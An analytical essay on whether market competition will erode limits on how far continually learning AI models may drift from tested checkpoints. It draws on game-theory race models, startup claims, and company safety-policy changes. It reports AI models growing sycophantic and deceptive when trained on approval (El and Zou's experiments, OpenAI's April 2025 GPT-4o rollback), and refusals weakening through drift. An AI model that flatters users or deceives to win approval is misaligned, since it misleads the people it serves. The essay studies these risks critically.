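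This helps anyone who wants to limit learning, because only eight numbers change after release. A developer could test three settings of each number in every combination, which makes 6,561 versions. Testing 4.19 million weights this way would be impossible. Eight numbers can still change a model's behaviour a great deal if they grow large enough, so the developer would need to cap them too. Sui and colleagues prove a limit on how far their training can move the code, but that doesn't by itself limit how far the outputs can change.

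On two of the tasks, they also measured how much each shared direction helped with each request. After adjusting for differences in overall sensitivity, differences between requests from the same person accounted for 83% and 61% of the variation. A fixed system that reads each request carefully can respond to those differences without learning anything new about the person.

A developer can personalise a model without training on individual users. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) studies networks that generate an adapter for each user without changing the base model. A developer that keeps such a network fixed after release can inspect the adapters it generates for thousands of sample users before release.

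Weights seem better suited to storing a person's style than facts about their life or work. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) trained one adapter per user and found that the adapters reproduced style faithfully but produced confident, false facts where the user's history had gaps. An adapter trained on a programmer's past work might pick up how she names variables but produce a false deadline for a project she had never mentioned. One safety advantage of private adapters is that they leave the base model intact, so deleting an adapter restores the vetted checkpoint for that user. But a company with a million users would have a million slightly different models and could test only a sample of them.

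### Engram and the value of training on top of notes

Those personalisation tests all involve short histories and simple tasks. Companies have far more material, and the start-up Engram sells models trained on it. AI Engineer's *Engram*, a profile of the company, describes its first product as a service for agents working in large shared workspaces. Engram is developing agents with Notion, which makes workplace software, and Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. Its work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in August 2026.

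*Cartridges* (2025) describes a way to train a compact memory that a model can load in place of a set of documents. A model first generates practice conversations about the documents, including some questions that require combining a document with outside knowledge. Training on these conversations produces the memory. It holds the internal signals a model would compute while reading, so the base weights need not change. A person can't read this memory, so it lacks the main safety advantage of written notes.

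Harvey and Engram built a test that shows why notes and search may not be enough. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes an invented law firm with 266 client matters, 9,288 files and about 108 million tokens of text. Agents have to answer questions whose evidence is scattered across the files, often with no obvious keyword to search for. Two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, met only about half of the grading criteria and took five minutes or more per task. They mostly reasoned well about what they found, but stopped searching too soon. Neither model got everything right on any of the tasks that required the longest lists of findings.

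Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) measures how much training adds once a model already has good notes. The researchers used the law firm, a data warehouse for an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's own Notion workspace. A separate agent wrote the notes, and a program improved the instructions. The researchers then held both fixed and trained an open model (a 27-billion-weight Qwen on two of the workspaces) by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accuracy and a penalty for cost. On questions not used in training, the trained models were 7 to 20 points more accurate than the same models with the same notes before training. They also beat frontier models that had the notes.

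This is the cleanest comparison available of text alone with text plus weight changes, because only the weights differ. But it comes from the company that sells the training, which helped build one of the benchmarks and whose own files were used to make the other. The starting models were also fairly small, which may have left more room for improvement. Still, 7 points is a lot to give up, and many customers would choose a product on that basis.

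A model trained once on an early version of the notes still beat an untrained one after the notes had undergone 23 million tokens of edits. Engram concludes that the model had learned general ways of using notes, such as which to read and when to go back to the original files. This is the most important result for limits on online learning, because a developer could train such a model once, test it, freeze it, and supply new information through the notes. Training cost between 5% and 30% as much as building the notes.

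Engram's backers and partners make much bigger claims, mostly about cost. Engram (2026) claimed in its launch announcement to match or outperform frontier models with up to 100 times fewer tokens. Kleiner Perkins, which led its latest funding round, repeats the claim in *Engram* (2026). The most extreme example is in *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, another investor.

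| Claim | Who makes it | Basis given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 to 20 points more accuracy than notes alone | Engram | Held-out tasks in three workspaces |
| Close to frontier quality with about a tenth of the tokens | Notion's cofounder, quoted by Engram | Trials in Notion, no figures |
| Frontier quality or better with 1% to 10% of the tokens | Engram, Kleiner Perkins | No benchmark named |
| Answers in 100 tokens that take frontier models 100,000 | Engram's chief executive, on Sequoia Capital's podcast | An example in conversation |

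Only the first row is a measurement that an outsider could try to repeat. The token savings may well be real for some questions, since a model that has already learned who runs the hiring process doesn't have to search for it. But a saving on one question doesn't establish an average. The company advertises savings of up to a hundredfold, but the partner with a product in testing reports a tenfold saving.

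The founders are more careful about the science. On the podcast, Dan Biderman, the chief executive, says that choosing whether to store something in weights or look it up is an unsolved problem, and that facts which keep changing are hard to store in weights. In a talk recorded in AI Engineer's *Scaling Compute on Context* (2026), Jack Morris, another founder, said that training directly on a company's documents works poorly because a model can fit the text almost perfectly and still fail to use it. In Engram's early experiments, more data or longer training eventually stopped helping.

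### What a tight limit would leave

When facts change, an assistant can get nearly all the benefit of learning them without new weights. Notes also remove much of the loss caused by an update cap, because the accumulated loss in the simple lag model grows with the square of the jump the weights have to make. If notes supply 80% of what the coding assistant needs after a library changes, the remaining jump is a fifth as large and the loss falls by 96%. The actual reduction would depend on how well the assistant finds and uses the notes.

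Knowing how to use them does seem to need weight changes, so the tightness of an anchor matters. The Pinsker bound used earlier implies that raising an average score by g requires moving the model at least 2g² nats on the prompts concerned. Engram's gains of 7 to 20 points therefore need at least 0.01 to 0.08 nats. Cursor's 2.28% gain needs at least 0.001 nats if the figure is in percentage points, and probably less if it is a relative change.

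An anchor of 0.02 nats on every prompt guarantees that a refusal rate falls by no more than 10 points, and it allows gains as large as Cursor's and the smallest of Engram's. An anchor of 0.0002 nats limits the fall to 1 point, but it would also limit improvement in anything to 1 point, which would remove almost all of the benefit of training. Real training usually needs more than these minimum distances to achieve the same gains.

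The remedies described earlier, anchoring only the doubtful requests or moving the reference after a round of testing, could avoid most of that loss. Moving the reference suits Engram's results, because one round of training stayed useful for so long, but it suits Composer less well because Cursor's method depends on frequent releases. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and testing each one separately would be expensive.

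For individual users, retrieval combined with a small personal code probably preserves most of the fit measured so far. LINEUP's results suggest that unrestricted private adapters are the worse choice for people with short histories. But Salemi and Zamani found that adapters improve with more data, which suggests they may be the better choice for heavy users, who may also be the customers companies most want to keep.

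The loss over several years is still hard to estimate. Engram's founders want a model that keeps deepening its knowledge of one company's work, as a long-serving employee does, and a tight anchor would rule that out. So far this is an aspiration. Morris's talk included a graph of skill against computing power spent on the same documents, with a rising curve drawn above one that flattens out. The rising curve is a sketch of what Engram hopes to achieve.

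## The argument that competition loosens limits

The argument that competition will loosen limits on online learning has four premises: tight limits reduce capability, customers notice the difference and will pay for the extra capability, some rival will offer looser limits, and a company that loosens its limits bears only part of the resulting harm. If all four are true, a company that keeps tight limits loses customers to one that doesn't, and limits loosen across the industry even if every company would prefer that they all stay tight.

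### Two companies and one limit

In an invented example, two companies sell coding assistants, and each earns $50 million a year while both keep their assistants close to a vetted checkpoint. If only one company loosens its limit, it takes $8 million in revenue from the other. Loosening also costs a company $3 million a year in expected harm to itself, such as refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation. If both loosen, neither takes revenue from the other, but each still bears the $3 million cost.

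| One company's earnings ($ million) | Rival keeps its limit | Rival loosens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its limit | 50 | 42 |
| Loosens | 55 | 47 |

Loosening earns the company $5 million more whatever the rival does. Both therefore loosen and earn $47 million, less than the $50 million they would have earned if both had kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A company gains from loosening alone only if the revenue it takes from its rival exceeds its own expected loss. If that revenue falls from 8 to 2, a company that loosens alone earns 49, so both companies keep the limit. The same is true if the revenue stays at 8 but the company's expected loss rises to 9.

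A company can lose more from loosening its limit even when the total harm stays the same, because it may bear a larger share of that harm. Suppose each loosened assistant causes $12 million of expected harm a year, and loosening earns the company more than $3 million but less than $9 million. A company that bears a quarter of the harm loses $3 million and loosens its limit, while one that bears three quarters loses $9 million and keeps it. Whether companies loosen their limits therefore depends on how much capability the limits remove and on who pays for the harm.

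The example assumes that the companies compete for a fixed amount of revenue. If looser learning also made the assistants more valuable, each company might earn an extra $4 million when both loosened, for a total of $51 million each. Neither would then want an agreement to keep the limits, and only outsiders would lose.

Companies can also loosen a limit a little at a time. The first steps probably gain the most, so suppose a company that removes a share x of its limit takes $8(2x − x²) million from its rival, while its own expected loss is $9x million. Its earnings are highest where 16(1 − x) = 9, or x ≈ 0.44. A company that would never drop its limit entirely would therefore still remove 44% of it, for a net gain of about $1.5 million. It would keep the whole limit if any loosening also brought a fixed loss of more than $1.5 million, such as from the embarrassment of breaking a public promise.

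### How much capability is at stake

The first premise is weak if a company can get most of the benefit of learning without changing the weights. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the blogger HunterJay argues that it can. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that it always sees and longer documentation that it can look up. Any gain in intelligence comes from the developer's next model.

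HunterJay imagines a model that can read a million tokens at once and reserves half of that space for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which compresses the old memories and continues working. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that half would last 500 days.

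HunterJay is fairly confident that this can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but concedes that current models are not very good at writing or using such notes. Engram's gains of 7 to 20 points from training on top of good notes also suggest that notes alone fall short of training, though a single round of training before release could provide part of the benefit without unlimited learning.

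Steven Byrnes thinks the gap is far larger for research that creates new ideas. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring new ways of thinking, and argues that the second requires changing weights. He says no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without the 20 years of learning in between.

In the discussion below the post, Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read during use. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject. The concepts in linear algebra depend on one another, so a reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. A language model has only a fixed number of processing steps, called layers, to make sense of the text before it writes each token. If it writes itself notes,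 it reads them with the same unchanged weights, so Byrnes expects it to find the notes as unintelligible as the textbooks.

One commenter replies that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that each later step starts from a clearer account of the earlier ones. The commenter also doubts that automating AI research requires work as deep as inventing linear algebra, because models have already learned the relevant fields in training. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, so his prediction rests on the argument about layers and his reading of how current models fail.

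HunterJay and Byrnes could both be mostly right, because they have different work in mind. Notes and regular releases may be enough for accounting or customer service, which would leave little commercial reason to loosen the limits. If Byrnes is right about research, limits could remove nearly all the capability that matters for it. AI companies are among the few customers that do such research.

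### Whether customers would notice

A difference in capability affects sales only if customers can detect it, and small differences are hard to detect. Suppose a limited assistant succeeds on 70% of tasks and an unlimited one on 72%. A programmer who gave each of them 100 comparable tasks would see the limited one do at least as well about 40% of the time. If the rates were 60% and 80%, that would happen about 0.1% of the time.

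The company has much more data than any one programmer. With 10,000 tasks for each version, a difference of 2 points is about three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The company can advertise the result, and a large buyer can run its own trial. Customers who never notice the difference may also gradually move to the assistant that wastes slightly less of their time. A small loss of capability would therefore probably reduce sales slowly, while a loss of 20 points could drive customers away within weeks. In the two-company example, only the larger loss would make the gain from loosening large.

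### Whether a rival would go first

Only a handful of companies can train a leading model, and looser limits on learning add expenses. HunterJay points out that a customer with a private version of the weights may have to retrain it whenever a new model comes out. The provider also saves less from batching, which means processing many customers' requests together on the same weights. These costs make a company less likely to offer every customer a freely learning model, though they don't apply when all users share the same updates.

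In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues consider it "somewhat unlikely" that AI companies will release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public. They expect the risks to deter companies, especially if more readable methods can already do most office jobs.

They are less confident about open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and change. Once continual learning is widespread, they expect someone to release an open agent with unbounded updates. No company could prevent that by limiting its own agents. If the open agent were much more capable than bounded ones, companies with closed models might release unbounded agents too.

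Unlimited learning is only one part of what makes a product good, so an open release may not put much pressure on the leaders. An open model that starts 10 points behind and gains 7 from unlimited learning is still 3 points behind. The pressure becomes serious when the open model starts close to the leaders, or when its gain from unlimited learning exceeds their head start.

### Who pays for the harm

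El and Zou state the fourth premise directly in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They write that the public typically bears harms such as deceptive sales pitches and disinformation, and that the organisation using the AI may pay only if a court finds it liable.

When the harm does fall on the company, competition can instead encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Safety work lowers the costs a business bears from accidents like bad legal advice, so the business can sell more and take customers from its rivals.

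For example, two such businesses might sell moderately close substitutes, each at a cost of 0.4 per sale, including accidents, where 1 is the most any customer would pay. By Tsoy's formula, if only one business cuts its cost to 0.3, its profit rises by 49%, before the expense of the safety work, and its rival's falls by 11%. If both cut their costs to 0.3, each one's profit rises by only 36%. The extra gain from being the only one to cut costs leads both to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

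Tsoy's result applies only partly to limits on online learning. Tsoy assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful, which removes the first premise. The analysis also covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes. It finds that the provider may invest too little in safety, because its fees capture only part of what that work is worth to the businesses. The developer who decides how far a model may drift is in the provider's position.

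### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, so e measures how much the team minds losing.

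Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. These effects balance when

s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability and where they know everyone's. With μ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

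| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

For online learning, s corresponds to the tightness of the limit, and μ to how much the products differ for other reasons. When those differences are large compared with the capability lost to the limit, μ is high and a team gains little by skimping on safety. In the model, teams skimp even though a disaster would destroy everything the winner hoped to gain. Making a company bear its own losses may therefore not be enough to prevent skimping when the prize for winning is very large.

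Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. Erosion of limits would look similar, although they calculate the end point directly rather than modelling each step. Their model also fits software imperfectly because only one team can win the race, and only once, whereas companies selling coding assistants can share a market for years and react to each other.

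*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such reactions. In the model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

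When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is that both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and both firms hold back to let safety catch up. In between, either outcome can last. For two evenly matched firms at the safety threshold, holding back is at least as profitable as racing only if the effective risk of disaster is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose full-speed progress by both firms raises their profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves at 60% of that speed. The threshold for the risk of disaster is then 0.4 × 0.1, or 4% a year. If the risk were a constant 3% a year, the firms would do better to race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 26%. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. They note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

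Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The same is true in the two-company example if the companies compete year after year. Suppose each company keeps its limit until it discovers that the other has loosened, and then loosens permanently. A company that secretly loosens its limit earns 55 a year until it is discovered and 47 a year afterwards, while it would earn 50 a year if both kept their limits. If the companies value next year's earnings at 70% of this year's, keeping the limit is more profitable as long as discovery takes less than about 16 months. If the gain from loosening rises from 8 to 20, discovery has to come within about five months, and a company could easily hide a slightly higher update cap for that long.

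The two models therefore give different results on whether it helps for competitors to know what their rivals are doing. In the one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge often makes things worse, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. In an ongoing market, it discourages breaches, because rivals can see and respond to them. Companies that sell AI products deal with each other repeatedly, so the second result seems the better guide to limits on online learning.

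*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. In the two-company example, the contest accounts for the $8 million, and the danger to others is the $9 million of harm that they bear when a company loosens its limits. Making companies pay for harm would address the danger to others without reducing the contest. The paper also cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

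*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the gloomier conclusion that countries racing each other will push alignment, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend, down to a "minimum viable floor". It assumes that countries value being ahead more than being safe, and that alignment slows the growth of capability. If the second assumption is false, the conclusion does not follow. For companies, the floor could be fairly high, because what is viable depends partly on their own losses and the law.

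Harm can also build up more slowly than revenue. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The unsafe choice always earns more in the current round, and its only downside is a private risk that grows with each unsafe choice. Drift may work similarly, because a month of looser learning brings in revenue at once while refusals weaken over many months. A company that reviewed only the latest month would underestimate the harm.

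### Training models to win an audience

All of these models describe imagined companies. El and Zou instead trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience, and measured what else changed. The language models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

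For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different life stories, who explained their reactions and picked the message they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the messages that won a majority. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. A stronger model then checked the test messages for harmful content, such as claims that contradicted the product description. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

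The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its original version is above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Type of harm | Rate before | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
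| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in five of the six rows and nearly tripled in the clearest case, but most of the absolute changes are small. Qwen's 40% relative increase in misrepresentation is a rise from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13, with almost no gain in sales to explain it. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained less disinformation.

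El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales figure raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

The gains in persuasion seem to be real. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The increase in harm is less certain. With a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

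El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might punish lies that a simulated audience can't check. A buyer can return a watch case advertised as silicone if it turns out to be another material. That correction works less well when someone other than the buyer is harmed, as with the programmer who wants exploit code.

The experiment supports one step in the argument about limits, that learning from customers' approval can make a model more persuasive and less honest at the same time. It did not compare learning with and without an anchor, and no company in it had to decide whether to keep one. However, El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which a KL penalty reduced a related kind of misalignment but lowered performance, which is the trade-off the first premise describes.

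### Keeping the learner inside and selling snapshots

A company might avoid the dilemma by building an unbounded learner and not selling it. Subramani and colleagues are unsure how likely this is, but they think it plausible if open-source rivals don't force the company to sell the learner and regulators don't object to a wide gap between what the company uses and what it sells. The company would use the learner mostly internally and give access to a few trusted partners working on hard research problems. Everyone else would get snapshots, frozen copies released as often as the company could test them thoroughly. Each snapshot would directly replace the one before.

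Customers might lose little. Suppose the internal learner improves by one point a month, and the company takes a monthly snapshot and tests it for two weeks. The version on sale is then two to six weeks old, so customers are about one point behind on average. A rival that cut its testing to two days would gain less than half a point, which is much less tempting than closing a 20-point gap.

Competition would push companies to shorten testing rather than loosen the limit directly. HunterJay observes that if releases came a day or an hour apart, the process would be practically the same as continual learning. Companies could therefore reach something like unlimited public learning by gradually shortening their tests, without anyone deciding to remove a limit.

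The case for loosening the limits would be stronger inside the company. Its own researchers would notice any gain in capability immediately, and if Byrnes is right, weight updates matter most for their work. Rivals would see the progress only when the company released the next snapshot, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that kind of delay makes mutual restraint harder. The tests would cover each frozen copy but not the later changes to the learner it came from.

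## What companies have done when limits met competition

No AI company is known to have published a limit on how far a released model may drift from its tested version, so the argument that competition would loosen such a limit has not yet been tested directly. The evidence comes from related cases, some much more similar to a limit on online learning than others. They include start-ups that sell learning from use, an OpenAI update that went wrong, and the slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026.

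### The money behind learning from use

Investors began funding continual learning before anyone had settled how to limit it. In April 2026, the venture capital firm a16z made its case in *Why We Need Continual Learning*, by Aubakirova and Bornstein. They concede that giving a frozen model the right text works and may remain the better approach. But they think it falls short on problems that need real discovery and on knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as the look of a tumour on a medical scan. Their commercial argument is that a model that learns from its own deployment becomes more valuable over time in a way that a frozen model with notes can't. If so, the gap between a learning product and a frozen one keeps growing, and so does the pressure to loosen any limit on learning.

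In the same essay, Aubakirova and Bornstein acknowledge the dangers, calling the separation between training and deployment a "safety, auditability, and governance boundary". Besides the testing and drift problems covered earlier, they warn that an attacker could feed a learning model poisoned data over a long period. They treat these as open research problems and don't propose a limit in the meantime.

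Trajectory, a start-up in this market, sells a platform for training models on the work their users do with them. Its co-founder described the method at a Sequoia Capital event. According to Karanam, in *Continual Learning*, the customer records everything an agent does, turns users' reactions into rewards, trains the model by reinforcement learning, compares it with the previous version and deploys it. Karanam estimates that this takes about 15 minutes of human work, not counting the wait for training.

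Karanam considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons a poor training signal. People accept nearly everything a coding agent does, he says, and find out five commits later that it broke something. He prefers to train on edits, undos and retries. Trajectory also keeps some learning out of the weights. News that a company has been delisted from a stock exchange, for example, belongs in text the agent can look up, as does one user's dislike of a particular tool.

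As a safeguard, Karanam recommends tests drawn from the customer's real traffic. These should catch a model that has become worse at its job. Like Cursor's tests, though, they could miss a model that has stopped refusing requests it should refuse, or one that gets worse slowly over many versions. He doesn't mention capping the size of an update or using a fixed reference.

Noeri, founded by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, launched in November 2026 with $110 million. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems* that Menlo Ventures led the funding round and that Snowflake and Cisco's investment arm took part. Noeri's software studies how a company works and proposes changes, such as new instructions, different tools or another model for one step of a job. Each proposal comes with an explanation and goes to a person for review.

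Human review limits the speed of learning. If each proposal takes ten minutes to check, one reviewer can approve at most 48 in an eight-hour day. Review works best for changes that a person can read. But on its home page, *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri also promises AI that "trains its own models" on the customer's work. A reviewer can read Noeri's reason for retraining a model, but can't tell from the new weights what the model has learned. The home page doesn't mention a cap on weight updates or a way to roll them back.

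These companies support the premise that somebody will offer faster learning, but they are weaker evidence that customers want learning without limits. Much of their appeal is cost and ownership. Choi told Bloomberg that Noeri wants customers who can't afford the most capable models and don't want to settle for a worse one. A small model that a company trains once, tests and freezes would meet that need. Figures from Engram, the start-up discussed earlier, also suggest that one round of training can stay useful for a long time.

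### An update trained on approval

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the closest recorded case to the failure that a limit on online learning should prevent. Part of the training signal came from users' reactions in the live product, and OpenAI fixed the problem by rolling back the update. The update wasn't strictly online learning, because OpenAI trained the new version, froze it and tested it before release.

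OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each aimed at the model's personality and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning for each update combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe, and whether users liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, including by validating their doubts or feeding their anger.

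A made-up example shows how a new signal can do this without anyone touching the old one. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.8, while users' thumbs score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs carry a share w of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

0.1(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.1 − 0.4w.

The lead disappears once w passes 25%, and training then favours flattery. In the penalty form of an anchor, a developer who adds a new reward without changing β runs a similar risk. The same penalty now has to offset more reward, so the anchor can weaken even though β hasn't changed.

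Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

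The newsletter Interconnects describes OpenAI's checks as fairly extensive, with something like hundreds of signals to review before a release. The failure is harder to dismiss because OpenAI didn't skip its tests to beat a rival. The tests that could block a launch covered direct harms by malicious users, while OpenAI used other measures of misbehaviour, such as deception, mostly to track progress.

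The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the flattering version for up to five days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

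The rollback worked, but conditions were favourable because the flaw was obvious and there was only one recent update to undo. A developer on Cursor's five-hour cycle could have shipped 19 more versions between the first release and the start of the rollback, and would then have had to work out which version introduced the flaw.

Some of the worst harm from chatbots may also never show up in a company's usage figures, because the people being harmed may well keep pressing thumbs-up. A New York Times article by Kashmir Hill, which prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode, described people whose mental state deteriorated because of their conversations with a chatbot.

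Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a competitor, so the case doesn't establish that competition forced the decision. It does support the more modest claim that the company favored its measurements when they showed that users liked a change and the only evidence against it was a few people's judgement. Competition would presumably lead a company to give user figures more weight. El and Zou's experiments, described earlier, showed that training on a simulated audience's approval can increase both persuasion and deception, and something similar happened here in a real product.

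OpenAI responded to the public embarrassment by tightening its rules. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the evidence against the model is hard to quantify. The promise would slow later updates if OpenAI kept it. The company also added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

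### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten days before that update, OpenAI had added a condition to its safety rules under which it could loosen them. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

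The last condition limits how far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards, since it can never be the least careful company. But if every other developer adopted the same clause, each could loosen its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful one. If that developer released open-weight models with no safeguards, the others' safeguards could be very weak. The condition on overall risk may not help much, because each company can truthfully argue that it adds only a little to a risk that already exists.

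In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly says that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic went further. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do so alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

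That is the clearest example here of a company loosening a limit and naming competition as a reason. The promise only loosely resembles a limit on online learning. It concerned whether to train new models at all and could have stopped the company's main business indefinitely, whereas a drift limit lowers the performance of a product by a few points while it stays on sale. However, a company could easily attach the same kind of condition to a drift limit, for instance by keeping its assistant within 0.02 nats of the vetted checkpoint unless a rival sells one that moves further.

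OpenAI's changes in the second half of 2026 mostly strengthened its safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, gives two reasons for doing so. One was a security incident during an evaluation that involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. If that means 20% on top of the usual computing, a fixed budget covers about 17% less work.

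In September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so *Path to Astra* commits the company to stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. The company was still writing the rules to put this into practice.

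The last of these comes closest to a rule for online learning, because it would apply while a model is still being trained. A model that learned from users all year would be in training all year. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines for internal training, and it is unclear whether they would ever cover small updates to a released product.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Stricter written rules are less effective if fewer people apply them, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI now has fewer people doing this work.

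### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two limits that seem to contradict the argument that competition erodes limits. Both apply to building new models and don't restrict what a released model may learn from its users.

In the first case, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

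The second was a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. This measure is closer to a limit on online learning than the first. Like the testing delay described earlier, it adds time to each round of learning, but here a round consists of the company using one model to help produce the next. It also applies inside the company, where the case for loosening limits is probably strongest.

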